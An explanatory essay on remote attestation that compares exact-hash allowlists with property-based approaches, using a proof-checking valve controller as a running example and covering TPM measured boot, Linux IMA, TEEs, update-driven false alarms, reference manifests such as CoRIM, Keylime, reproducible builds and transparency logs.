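# Attesting approved software by exact hash or by property

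## What does a device prove when it attests its software?

In remote attestation, a device gives a distant party signed evidence about the software it runs. A bank can use it to refuse transactions with a machine in an unknown state, and a hospital can use it to check a machine before sending it patient records. The evidence usually consists of cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, often 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated value. The distant party compares the hashes it receives with a list of hashes of approved software. A rival approach, property-based attestation, starts from the same mechanism but tries to establish that the software has a required property, whichever binary provides it.

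Attestation is needed because a device's software cannot be trusted to identify itself. A tampered program can report any version number, and the operating system and firmware beneath it may also have been tampered with. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, therefore concluded that the evidence has to begin at a part of the machine that its software cannot change.

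### A valve and a proof checker

Suppose that the controller in a chemical plant opens a valve only after a proof checker accepts a proof that the new setting keeps the pressure below a limit. A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact notation. Each statement must be a permitted starting assumption or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule of logic, such as the rule that allows "Q" once the list contains both "P" and "if P then Q". A proof checker is a program that tests each statement and rejects the whole proof if one fails. It does not have to find the proof, which may take great ingenuity. In checkers such as Lean and Rocq, a small component called the proof kernel does the testing, so the validity of accepted proofs depends on the kernel rather than on the large program around it.

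An accepted proof establishes a theorem only under the stated assumptions. If the plant's engineers left a second inlet out of their description of the pipes, a pipe can burst even though the proof is valid. Attestation does not correct such omissions. It is meant to show a safety inspectorate in another city that the controller runs the proof checker rather than a program that accepts everything. Some proposals for enforcing AI safety call for devices of this kind.

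### Who does what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester, here the controller, is the device that produces the evidence. The verifier judges the evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party, here the inspectorate, acts on the result by letting the plant run only while the controller passes.

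The verifier relies on two other roles. An endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the device's measuring and signing parts work correctly. A reference value provider, typically the software's maker, supplies reference values, which are the measurements that acceptable software will produce. One organisation can hold several roles, and the inspectorate might well run its own verifier.

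The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the controller sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the controller gives the evidence to the inspectorate, which forwards it to the verifier without reading it. Either way, the inspectorate needs to trust only the verifier, and the verifier can keep the reference values private.

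### One attestation, step by step

Many machines carry a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements in registers and signs them. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), another IETF document, gives the fullest account of an exchange with such a chip. It covers routers and similar equipment, but the same steps would work for the controller.

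Nothing has measured the first code that runs when the controller powers on. This code is the root of trust for measurement, and everyone involved has to assume that it is sound. It computes the hash of the next piece of code, records that hash, and only then starts the code. Each piece does the same for the next, so the firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the applications. A malicious program can still run, but its hash is recorded before it gains control. Sailer and colleagues distinguish this "trusted boot", which leaves the judgement to the distant party, from secure boot, in which the machine halts when a check fails.

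The record goes into one of the TPM's registers, of which a chip has between eight and twenty-four. Software cannot write a chosen value into such a register. It can reboot the machine, which clears the register to zero, or it can extend the register with a new measurement:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. After any number of extensions, the register holds a single value of fixed size, which depends on every measurement since the last reset and on their order. The device also writes each measurement to an ordinary log, noting which file or event it belongs to.

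The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using an attestation key whose private half never leaves the chip. The controller returns this signed package, called the quote, along with the log.

The verifier then checks the signature against a certificate that ties the attestation key to this device, since otherwise a compromised controller could pass on a quote from a healthy one. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, to detect a quote recorded earlier. Next it replays the log by starting a simulated register at zero, extending it with each entry in order, and comparing the result with the signed value. The log itself is not signed, so the verifier relies on this replay to detect changes to it. Finally, the verifier compares the entries with its reference values. According to Fedorkow and colleagues,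 a device that fails any of these checks should not be trusted.

In a toy version of the replay, all values are two-digit numbers, and H joins the old value and the measurement into one four-digit number and takes the remainder after division by 97. The bootloader's measurement is 41, the kernel's is 07 and the proof checker's is 58. Then someone replaces the kernel with an altered one whose measurement is 19.

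| Component | Approved software: measurement | Register afterwards | Altered kernel: measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (after reset) | | 00 | | 00 |
| Bootloader | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Kernel | 07 | 33 | 19 | 45 |
| Proof checker | 58 | 60 | 58 | 96 |

In the approved case, the kernel step turns 41 and 07 into 4107, which leaves a remainder of 33, and the last step turns 33 and 58 into 3358, which leaves 60. With the altered kernel, the register ends at 96, even though the proof checker is the same file with the same measurement. If the controller sends the true log (41, 19, 58), the replay gives 96, which matches the signed value, but the verifier finds that 19 is not among its reference values. If the controller sends a cleaned-up log (41, 07, 58), the replay gives 60, which does not match the signed value of 96. The result also depends on the loading order, so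 loading the checker before the approved kernel would have given 65.

With the toy hash, a corrupted controller at 96 could extend its register once more, with the value 63, and return it to 60. It could then send the cleaned-up log and pass. Sailer and colleagues' design relies on a cryptographic hash function to stop an attacker from finding a value that sets the register to a chosen result. Their 2004 system used SHA-1, for which researchers have since found collisions, meaning different inputs with the same hash. An attacker who can engineer a collision could swap a measured file for a malicious one unnoticed, so Fedorkow and colleagues recommend the newer TPM 2.0, which supports SHA-256.

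### From one value to an allowlist

For the early stages of booting, the verifier may need to check only one value, because the same code runs in the same order every time and an approved release has one correct final value. An operating system, however, opens files in an order that varies from run to run, so the register may have no single correct value. The verifier then has to validate the log by replaying it and look up each entry separately in its allowlist, the set of reference values it accepts.

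The more the machine measures, the longer that list has to be. Sailer and colleagues counted under 500 log entries on a workstation used for writing, programming and browsing, and about 250 on a typical web server. They called complete fingerprinting of the running software "surprisingly tractable". Their work became the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the part of the Linux kernel that hashes and logs files as they are used. Logs are now much longer. The IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* gives about 5,000 entries at boot under a reasonable policy, growing to 100,000 over time.

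One unfamiliar hash is usually enough to fail the whole machine, because a rogue program may interfere with the others unless it is isolated. But an unfamiliar hash can come from malware, a harmless program that nobody listed, or a recent security update, and the verifier can't tell which from the hash alone.

### What different machines measure

On a Linux machine with a TPM, IMA hashes a file when the system first accesses it, if the measurement policy covers that file. IMA then adds an entry to the log and extends a register, normally register 10. The first log entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which ties the files to the boot sequence. The system keeps opening files while the TPM prepares its signature, so the log may contain a few entries that the quote doesn't cover. The verifier replays the log until the computed register value matches the quoted one, and ignores any later entries.

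IMA has gaps that matter for the valve. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, acknowledges that IMA does not detect an attack that changes a program in memory after the first access. Sailer and colleagues also noticed that the kernel recognises a program file when it loads one, but not a script, which an interpreter reads like any other file. A proof checker that takes its starting assumptions from a data file has the same problem. If the policy leaves that file out, the approved checker can run with a false assumption and accept nearly anything, while its measurement still matches the approved value.

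A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor protects and whose initial contents are measured by the hardware or its firmware. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a wide range of TEE designs and found that they all use very similar measurement techniques, which produce a fingerprint of the starting state from one or more hashes of initial memory. In Intel's SGX, the protected area is an enclave that holds part of an application, and the fingerprint, called MRENCLAVE, covers the enclave's code and data as loaded. A quoting enclave supplied with the system then signs the report containing this fingerprint so that it can be used remotely (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*).

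This gives a far shorter list than IMA does, because the measurement excludes the operating system and the ordinary program that calls the enclave. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, point out that a malicious program can call a genuine enclave and tamper with its inputs and outputs while the attestation remains valid. In the plant, an enclave could run the approved checker faithfully while the program calling it submitted a proof about a different valve, or opened the valve regardless of the checker's answer.

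Confidential virtual machines, such as those based on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole guest operating system. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine's initial memory. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the usual way to cover files that the guest opens later, which is to run IMA inside the guest and extend its entries into the registers of a virtual TPM or into registers that TDX provides for this purpose. The verifier then again has to check a long log against a long allowlist.

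### Three claims and one signature

When the controller passes, the device's signature supports only the claim that this binary was loaded. It does not show that the binary is on the list or that it behaves as required. The inspectorate would like to conclude that the valve will stay shut unless the proof is good, but that conclusion treats these three claims as one.

Even the first claim holds only if the root of trust is sound, each stage measured the next, and the attestation key stayed secret. An attacker with physical access can undo all of this. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a counterfeit device containing a stolen TPM may be indistinguishable from the real one. The claim is also about the past. Sailer and colleagues describe a server that passes a check, is compromised, handles a transaction, reboots into its clean state and passes a second check. Their remedy is a TPM counter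 that can only increase. The firmware increments it at every boot and the kernel records it in the log, so the verifier can check whether the second log begins with the entire first log. If it does, the machine did not reboot in between, and anything harmful that it loaded during the transaction appears in the second log.

The second claim comes from the verifier's comparison, so it is only as reliable as the list the verifier uses. The reference value provider may sign the list separately, but that signature does not help if someone corrupted the software before its maker computed the hashes. Fedorkow and colleagues say that their procedure can show that a known package is in use and unmodified, but that the owner remains responsible for deciding whether it is the correct package for the job.

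Nothing in the exchange bears directly on the third claim. Sailer and colleagues assume that measuring code is enough to describe its behaviour. This is true in the sense that a hash identifies an exact program, and someone who has studied that program may know what it does, but that knowledge comes from studying the program. If the software is open source and its build always produces the same binary, a verifier can compute the reference value itself and so learn which source code is running, but it must still read that code or trust someone who has. Imamura observes that with proprietary software, the verifier can confirm only that something with the given digest is running, and must trust the provider for everything else. He traces this point to Sadeghi and Stüble in 2004.

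Suppose the checker with measurement 58 has a bug and accepts proofs that divide by zero. The controller loads it, its measurement is on the list, and the quote is genuine, so the valve opens based on a false theorem. The developers then fix the bug. The repaired checker has measurement 59, so the register ends at 61 instead of 60, and the verifier rejects the repaired checker until somebody adds 59 to the list.

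## Why do hash allowlists break when software is updated?

The developers may have changed only one line of code between checker 58 and checker 59, but the new version's hash is not on the verifier's list. Any change to a measured file can make the machine fail attestation in the same way, and many such changes are ordinary maintenance.

### Harmless changes

Security patches are the obvious cause, and one patch can affect many programs because programs commonly share libraries, which are files of ready-made code. If a patch changes a library that the proof checker uses, the checker's own hash stays the same, but the log now contains a library hash that isn't on the allowlist, so the verifier rejects the controller.

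A program's hash can change even when its source code does not. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions, and it usually produces a different binary depending on whether its options favor speed, small size or a particular processor. Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that hash attestation is incompatible with the variety of computers in use, because a program that runs on phones, desktops and servers has a different binary for each. Even the same compiler with the same options can produce different files, since some build tools write the date or the name of the working directory into their output. Reproducible builds are meant to remove this last kind of difference.

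Installing software can change files that the software's maker never supplied. A Linux package contains the program's files and often installation scripts, which the package manager runs. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, point out that these scripts may alter the system's configuration, and that the result can depend on the order of installation. If a database and a web server each add a line to the file that lists the machine's user accounts, two machines with the same software can have those lines in opposite orders, which gives the file a different hash on each machine. Ten such packages can be installed in 3,628,800 different orders. No package maker can supply a reference value for the file, because its contents depend on what else the owner installed and in what order.

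Load order can also change the combined register, as in the toy example, but it does not affect a verifier that looks up each log entry separately. Updates still cause a small problem for such a verifier because they don't remove old entries from the log. IMA adds an entry for the new version when the system first opens it, and the entry for the old version stays until the next reboot, so the allowlist has to contain the hashes of both versions until then.

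### How the list grows

Suppose a machine has c components and the verifier accepts v versions of each. If the verifier checks only one combined register, it needs a value for every combination of versions, or up to v^c values. With six components and four versions of each, that is up to 4^6 = 4,096 values. If the verifier checks the log instead, it needs one entry per version of each component, or c × v entries, which is 24 in this example.

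Each release adds far more values to the list of combined register values than to the list for checking the log. For example, a fifth version of one component adds 1,024 values to the first list and one to the second. Even with only four versions of each of the six components, if they could load in any order, each combination could occur in 720 orders. There would then be 2,949,120 possible register values, while the list for checking the log would still have 24 entries.

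These are upper limits, since some versions will not run together. Splitting the components among several registers also reduces the number of values the verifier needs. With three components in each of two registers, it needs 4^3 + 4^3 = 128 values, because it can check the registers separately.

The drawback of the short list is that its 24 entries allow all 4,096 combinations, including those that nobody has tested. A new checker with an old library passes if each is on the list, even if the two together misread a proof. A verifier that used combined values could approve only the few combinations that someone had tested.

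### Optional patches

Haldar and colleagues argued that a single program often has several patches, and that its users may apply any subset of them in any order, which causes "an exponential blowup in the space of possible binaries".

A user can apply or skip each of n optional patches, so there are 2^n possible sets, or 32 for five patches. If the order also matters, there is one way to apply none of the five, 5 ways to apply one, 5 × 4 = 20 ways to apply two, and 60, 120 and 120 ways to apply three, four and five, for a total of 326. This count grows faster than an exponential. Ten patches give 1,024 sets but 9,864,101 ordered selections.

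The number of hashes a verifier must list depends on which files the patches change. The table counts the hashes needed to accept every permitted state of the software, including the unpatched one, when the verifier checks each file in the log.

| How five patches reach the machine | Hashes needed |
|---|---|
| Each patch replaces a different file | 10 |
| Three patches alter one file and two alter another | 12 |
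| All five alter one file, and their order makes no difference | 32 |
| All five alter one file, and every order gives a different result | 326 |
| The maker issues five successive releases, each including the earlier fixes | 6 |

When each patch replaces a different file, the log removes the exponential growth, because the verifier needs only two hashes per file, whichever patches the user installs. The log doesn't help when all the patches alter the same file, because it has one hash for that file, which depends on every patch inside it. Haldar and colleagues had this second case in mind. In the scheme they criticised, the operating system signs a hash of each application's executable, so the verifier was already checking programs one by one.

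Their assumption about how people patch software fits present-day Linux less well. According to Ozga and colleagues, a Linux distribution's community packages each software release, and most distributions supply these packages already built. Users of a prebuilt package decide when to update but do not normally choose which fixes go into the binary, so its versions follow a single sequence. Haldar and colleagues accepted that a verifier can handle such linear upgrades by adding to its list, and that this is manageable for closed systems such as cash machines.

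The exponential count still applies to software that people compile themselves. Ten independent on/off build options can produce 1,024 binaries from one version of the source. The objection is therefore strong for machines whose owners build or modify their own programs, but weak for a plant controller that runs finished releases from one supplier.

### Updates that arrive before the list does

Keeping a hash allowlist up to date is harder than searching it, even when it has many thousands of entries. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), a paper on applications that control mobile radio networks, notes that although hash comparison is deterministic, a legitimate change can cause a mismatch when the trusted references are out of date. Haldar and colleagues expected approved lists to always lag behind the software in use. *DR@FT* (2010), which proposes a different attestation framework, found existing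 methods poorly suited to systems that often change through package installations and security policy updates.

Giving the verifier the new hashes before the machine installs the update would avoid the failure, but Ozga and colleagues called this difficult in practice because software dependencies are complex, the configuration depends on the order of installation, and security updates come at unpredictable times. If the plant's controller installs a patch at 2 a.m. and the inspectorate adds the hash at 9 a.m., the plant stands idle for seven hours although nothing is wrong with it.

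The best direct evidence of such false alarms comes from Keylime, an open-source system that combines TPM quotes with the IMA log. An agent on each machine sends both to a verifier, which keeps checking them for as long as the machine runs. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a single measured file missing from the allowlist puts the machine into a failed state.

*Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the system and, according to Sasaki and colleagues, showed experimentally that unexpected operating-system updates can make attestation fail and raise false alarms. Dynamically generated policies reduced the problem, but verification still relied on continuous online monitoring. The study also found tampering that the attestation missed.

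Keylime's policy tool can generate an allowlist from the package repository that supplies the updates. If the operator runs the tool whenever the repository changes, and the machines install only from that repository and only after the new list is in force, the list will already contain the hashes of the packaged files when the verifier checks them. It will still lack the hash of a configuration file that an installation script rewrites on the machine, because no package contains the finished version. Automatic generation also approves any software that enters the repository, whether or not anyone has examined it.

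How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the operator has set the system to respond. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which the researchers ran a script that was not on the allowlist. Keylime detected it in under a second. After about three seconds, the other servers had reset their encrypted connections to the machine, and it was cut off from the network. An unlisted file from a security update would have triggered the same response.

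IBM uses Keylime to check the firmware and operating-system components of its cloud hardware, and Peters and Almasi (2021) report that a machine must pass before it may run any customer's workload. In such a system, a hash missing from the allowlist can take a healthy server out of use. Ozga and colleagues mention that operators may also restart or reinstall machines that fail. If the installation image is older than the patch, the reinstalled machine passes the check but is vulnerable again.

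### Data that the machine can no longer read

In the cases so far, a person could always fix the mismatch by adding an entry to the verifier's list. That is harder when data is sealed. To seal data, a machine has its TPM encrypt it so that the TPM will decrypt it only while a condition is met, usually that certain registers hold specified values. An operator might seal the key to an encrypted disk this way, so that a thief who starts the machine with different software cannot read the disk.

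Suppose the plant's controller keeps a secret key for sending commands to the valve, and has sealed it to the register value 60. After the developers' repair, the register ends at 61, so the TPM does not release the key and the controller cannot operate the valve, even if the inspectorate has already added 59 to its allowlist. The TPM compares the register with the value the key was sealed to, but does not read the log, so it cannot detect that only the checker changed or that someone approved the new version. The reduction from v^c to c × v therefore does not apply to data sealed in this simple way.

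The controller can avoid the lockout by preparing for the update. While the old software is still running and the register is at 60, it unseals the key, calculates that the repaired checker will bring the register to 61, and reseals the key to that value. But the prediction has to cover everything that goes into the register. If a kernel update arrives at the same time and changes the kernel's measurement from 07 to 08, the register ends at 64 and the key stays locked. The operator then needs a copy of the key from somewhere else. The program that reseals the key also has to be trustworthy, since it controls which future software can use the key.

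Predicting register values is practical for the early boot stages, which run in a fixed order. It is much harder for the register that IMA extends, because its value can vary from run to run. However, *PDRIMA* (2025) cites a protocol by Sassu and colleagues that seals keys to predictable values of that register.

### Waiting, or looking away

Operators who expect an update to cause an outage have a reason to postpone it. Haldar and colleagues predicted in 2004 that clients might have to hold off on patches to keep working with remote attestation. Until the allowlist includes the new version's hash, the machines that pass are the ones still running the old version, with any vulnerability that the patch would have fixed.

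The other way to avoid alarms is to stop checking the files that cause them. Keylime accepts a list of files and directories to exclude, and changes to anything on it never cause a failure. Excluding a file is reasonable if it changes constantly and cannot affect what the machine does, such as a record of past temperatures. It is risky for code and for files that control how a program behaves. An entry can also be a pattern that covers a whole directory, including files that do not exist yet, so an intruder could put a program there and run it without failing the check.

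At the plant, the most tempting file to exclude would be the one with the checker's starting assumptions, because the engineers have to revise it whenever they alter the pipes. Each revision changes the file's hash and stops the plant until the inspectorate responds. Excluding the file would prevent these stoppages, but an intruder could then add a false assumption unnoticed. Ozga and colleagues' Trusted Software Repository instead rewrites packages so that a verifier can recognise the results of installing them.

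### The case for strict hashing

A defender of exact hashes can reply that the verifier is working correctly when it rejects an unfamiliar file. The script in the 2019 test was harmless, but an intruder's script would also have produced a hash that nobody had approved. Only someone who knows that an update was authorised can recognise the alarm as false, and the hash does not show this. The verifier should therefore treat any change the operator has not reported to it as a possible attack.

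Updates can also deliver attacks. Ozga and colleagues cite a case in which a compromised mirror, a server that holds a copy of a distribution's packages, supplied a vulnerable version of some software that gave an attacker remote access. A verifier that accepted every change made by the package manager could have let that version through. They also describe attackers who offer an old package that has a genuine signature but a known vulnerability. An exact allowlist blocks the old package if the operator has removed its hash.

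Strict checking takes little computing time. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* reports no noticeable slowdown when compiling the Linux kernel as root, which made IMA measure all of the activity. The harder part is keeping the list current, and the difficulty depends on how often the software changes and who decides when. On a cash machine or plant controller with a few planned updates a year, unexpected hashes are rare enough for someone to investigate each one. On a server that updates itself weekly, they might not be. If each update caused one alarm and there was one real intrusion in the year, 52 of the 53 alarms would be false, and whoever had dismissed the first dozen would probably not look closely at the next. Ozga and colleagues conclude that such false alarms make integrity monitoring unreliable.

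The defence is therefore convincing for the valve, provided that the controller installs no update until the inspectorate has approved its hash. This rule prevents false alarms, but it delays every update, including urgent ones. If approving checker 59 takes a week, the controller runs checker 58 for that week, and checker 58 passes attestation even though it accepts proofs that divide by zero.

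## Who keeps the list of approved hashes, and how?

The controller runs the faulty checker for a week because several shorter delays add up as the new hash moves from the developers' build server to the inspectorate's verifier. Somebody then also has to take 58 off the list. This step is easier to miss, because an outdated hash can stay on the list for months without causing any alarm, while a missing one stops the plant within hours.

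### One release, from build to revocation

The developers build checker 59 from the repaired source and hash the finished binary. They have to hash the exact file they ship, because if a packager later strips debugging data from it or attaches a signature, their hash will match no file that any controller runs. They then put the hash into a manifest, a structured file that names the software and lists its reference values, and sign and publish the manifest. The inspectorate downloads it, checks the signature and adds 59 to its allowlist. For a while its verifier accepts both checkers.

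| Step | Who takes it | What happens if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Build the repaired version | Developers | Every controller keeps the faulty checker |
| Measure the binary | Developers | The update can reach controllers before anyone has a hash to approve |
| Sign the hash | Developers | The inspectorate cannot tell a genuine hash from one that an intruder sent |
| Publish the manifest | Developers | Controllers that install the update fail attestation |
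| Import the manifest | Inspectorate | The same controllers fail, although the right hash is public |
| Retire the old hash | Inspectorate | An intruder can reinstall the old checker and pass |
| Revoke a hash after a flaw comes to light | Developers and inspectorate | Controllers with a known flaw keep passing |

Retirement is the planned removal of an old hash at the end of the overlap. Revocation is the urgent removal of a hash whose software has a serious flaw. If no replacement exists yet, the inspectorate has to choose between stopping the plant and letting it run on a checker it knows is faulty.

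The overlap is the dangerous period. Suppose the inspectorate oversees 200 controllers and their operators update ten a day. If the inspectorate removes 58 on the first evening, 190 controllers stop. If it waits until the twentieth day, an intruder has those 20 days to put checker 58 back on any controller, including those already patched. Installing the patch does not prevent this, because checker 58 passes attestation until the inspectorate removes it from the list.

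The verifier can shorten the exposure by recording what each device has run. Once a controller has attested checker 59, the verifier refuses 58 from that controller but still accepts it from the others. Each controller is then open to the old flaw only until its own update, an average of 10.5 days instead of 20. However, this also locks out an operator who goes back to 58 because the update failed.

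Removing a hash also affects only later checks. In the passport model, a controller whose signed result is valid for 24 hours can keep presenting it for up to a day after the inspectorate revokes 58. An attacker who can block the verifier's downloads can keep it from receiving the revocation. An expiry date on the manifest limits how long this works. With a 30-day manifest, the blocked verifier stops accepting 58 after at most 30 days. But if the publisher is late with a renewal, every healthy controller fails its check once the old manifest expires.

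### The Trusted Computing Group's manifest

One of the two main manifest formats comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM. Its *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024) requires a signed file, the base RIM, with the product's name and version, a unique identifier, the organisation that created the manifest, the device's manufacturer and model, and at least one hash. The hashes can be the reference values themselves. The specification's example is a small connected device with two firmware files and a SHA-256 hash for each.

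For a larger product, the base RIM can instead contain the hashes of separate files, called support RIMs, that hold the reference values. The base RIM's signature then protects all of them, since altering a support file changes its hash. A PC manufacturer can include its suppliers' manifests in the same way without invalidating the suppliers' signatures.

Several organisations may change a machine before and after its owner receives it, and the specification gives each a way to publish the values it alters. A reseller that installs an operating system issues a supplemental manifest. An IT department can do the same when it sets a firmware password or changes the boot order, either of which may change a TPM register. Supplemental manifests help with values the software's maker cannot predict, but only if the IT department has a signing key and uses it after each change.

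When the maker issues a patch, it creates a new manifest that contains a patch flag and the previous manifest's identifier and SHA-256 digest. A verifier can use these links to put the manifests in order, but they only point backwards. The manifest for checker 58 doesn't mention checker 59, so a verifier that never received the newer manifest has no reason to stop accepting 58.

The specification also allows a third party to countersign the time of the maker's signature, so that a verifier can keep using a manifest after the maker's certificate has expired. This is useful for a plant controller that may run for decades, but it removes one way that old hashes automatically stop being accepted.

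### CoRIM

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a more compact format, CoRIM, for the IETF. It is not yet a standard. Version 12 of the draft, dated 1 November 2026, is still in the working group's last call for comments, which began in October 2025. Michael Richardson, who is shepherding the draft through the process, judged in August 2025 that it was needed and well designed but "quite complex/tedious". He also noted that nearly everyone who had implemented it was one of its authors.

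A CoRIM is a container for tags, each of which describes a component or lists other tags. The draft includes a small example entry with these fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| id | adee8cd4… | Identifies the manifest |
| profile | an example profile | Identifies extra rules for reading the manifest; a verifier that does not recognise the profile must reject the whole manifest |
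| tag-id | 315cfc02… | Identifies this tag |
| class-id | c0de | Identifies the kind of component |
| raw-value | 6094685f… | The measurement expected from that component |
| dependent-rims | two addresses | Where to find a related manifest |

An entry for the repaired checker would identify the checker instead of "c0de" and give its hash as the expected measurement. Optional fields hold the creator's name and an expiry date. Each acceptable state normally needs its own entry, so during the overlap there would be one for 58 and one for 59. An entry can also apply to a single device rather than a kind of component, so the inspectorate could approve 58 only for the controllers still waiting for the update.

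CoRIM separates mistakes in a manifest from changes in the software. If the developers mistyped a hash, they reissue the tag with a higher tag-version or issue a new tag with a "replaces" link, and the verifier must then disregard the replaced tag. Neither method is meant for checker 58, because its hash was correct.

The inspectorate can retire a tag by leaving it off a tag list, provided the verifier's owner requires the verifier to use only listed tags. All the tags on a list take effect together, and if the verifier lacks any of them, it rejects the entire list. A tag list can also exclude untested combinations of software. If the only active tags are those for one tested version of each component, only the tested combination passes.

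Every tag list must have an end date. If the January list contains the tag for 58 and the February list contains only the tag for 59, 58 may lose approval as soon as the February list arrives or only when the January list expires, because the draft leaves it to the verifier's policy how to combine lists. Birkholz and colleagues define the validity period as the time for which the signer promises to maintain information about the manifest's status. The verifier therefore still has to look up that status and can't assume that the software is safe until the end date.

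Instead of revoking a version of a component, a vendor can use the format to flag a known vulnerability in it and state that the next version has none. The verifier's owner then decides what to do. A plant might prefer to run checker 58 for one more day, with an engineer approving each valve change by hand.

### Three lists in use

Keylime's operators usually make their own lists. Keylime's policy tool can take hashes from package repositories, an installed file system, the small file system that Linux loads during startup, or the IMA log of a running machine, and it can merge them into one list. Unlike the repositories, the log covers the configuration files that installation scripts rewrite. But if an intruder's program was already running on that machine, its hash also goes on the list, and every machine that runs the program will pass. Taking the log from a freshly installed test machine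 reduces this risk.

A list made from a repository can also approve too much, because the tool includes the files from the packages it finds there. If the repository keeps superseded packages for customers who need them, their hashes stay on the list even if it is regenerated every night. To drop old hashes, an operator first has to remove the old packages from a private copy of the repository. The tool can sign the finished list to protect it from later tampering, but the signature is the operator's, not the software maker's.

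Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs packaged applications inside TEEs, keeps the list in a separate service. According to the project's *Reference Value Provider Service (RVPS)*, the service takes in records of where software came from, verifies them, extracts the reference values and stores those values for the verifier to query. The project's *Reference Values* says that the tool for supplying values is separate from the administrator's tool because the supplier may be a different party. In the plant, the checker's developers could supply the hashes while the inspectorate ran the verifier.

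An administrator of Confidential Containers can also register values by command, without any record of the software's origin. In Red Hat's packaging, the list is stored in a configuration object on the cluster, so anyone who can edit that object can approve software. Those approvals affect access to secrets, because the verifier is part of Trustee, which NVIDIA describes as including a key broker that releases keys and credentials only when policy allows. A vulnerable old version of an application can still get the key to its data if its hash stays on the list, and an updated version can't get the key if its hash is missing. Unlike a key sealed to a TPM register, this key becomes available again as soon as someone corrects the list.

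NVIDIA does nearly all of this work for its own graphics processors. It generates the manifests as part of building its drivers and firmware, signs them, and serves them from a central repository. This removes most of the delay between building a release and publishing its hash. NVIDIA also considers it an advantage to keep the values outside the customer's systems, because an intruder in those systems might change them. But the customer depends on one company's server, and NVIDIA collects IP addresses and each processor's unique identity to provide the attestation service. NVIDIA's attestation services were due to start requiring an API key in August 2025.

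According to an IETF wiki page, the service offers manifests in CoRIM or in SWID, an older format on which the Trusted Computing Group's format is based. The CoRIM standard is unfinished, which already causes some problems. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the CoRIM files for its network devices follow version 6 of the draft, from October 2024, and may change once the standard is final. The NSA's *RIM Tool* can write both kinds of manifest, but HIRS, the attestation project it works with, so far reads only the Trusted Computing Group's format for PCs.

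NVIDIA's software requests a manifest by exact version, such as driver 535.104.05 for one family of chips, the example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*. If the service has no manifest for that version, the lookup fails, an error listed in NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. When the driver is too new for the list, this is the familiar false alarm. When the driver is too old, the verifier fetches the old manifest and the measurements match, as long as NVIDIA still serves that manifest and its certificate remains valid.

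NVIDIA can revoke a certificate behind a driver's manifest, and its *GPU Claims* includes fields for these certificates' expiry dates and revocation status. But if one certificate covers many manifests, revoking it to withdraw a bad manifest also withdraws the good ones. To reject a single old driver, the verifier's owner may need a separate rule about which versions are recent enough.

### Rebuilding the binary

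In all of these systems, the verifier trusts someone else's claim that the listed hash belongs to the right program. A reproducible build removes some of the need for that trust. The inspectorate compiles the published source of checker 59 with the same compiler and settings that the developers used, then hashes the result. If the hash is 59, the published binary matches the source, and it no longer matters whether an intruder had access to the developers' build server.

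If the hash is 62, the inspectorate knows only that something differs. The cause may be a backdoor or a date that the compiler wrote into the file, and someone has to compare the two binaries to find out. Comparing hashes is therefore of little use until the developers make the build reproducible. The inspectorate can also share the work among three independent organisations and approve a hash only when two of them obtain it. An attacker then has to corrupt two organisations, but the plant has to wait for the second result.

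Someone still has to read the source, since checker 58 would have passed this test too. And if the rebuilders all use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary and agree on its hash.

Outsiders cannot perform the test on closed-source software. The maker can give the source to a testing laboratory, which rebuilds the program and confirms the hash, but everyone else then has to trust the laboratory, unless the build ran on a machine that can attest to what it did.

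### Publishing every approval

A transparency log is a public list of approved hashes, and it does not require the source code. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove one without being noticed. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, in which each value above the bottom row is the hash of the two values below it.

The toy hash used earlier joins two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 97. In a log with checkers 56, 57, 58 and 59, the first pair gives 5657, which leaves 31, and the second gives 5859, which leaves 39. Joining those remainders gives 3139, which leaves 35. This is the root, which the operator signs. To prove that 59 is in the log, the operator supplies only 58 and 31. The verifier hashes 58 with 59 to get 39, then 31 with 39 to get 35, and compares that with the signed root. A proof for a log with about a million entries needs 20 such values.

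If the operator secretly replaced 58 with 61, the root would be 44, and anyone who had kept the signed root of 35 could expose the change. As the log grows, the operator can prove in a similar way that the new root still covers all the old entries. The operator could still keep two logs and show one to the inspectorate and the other to the public. To catch this, the people who use the log have to compare the roots they receive.

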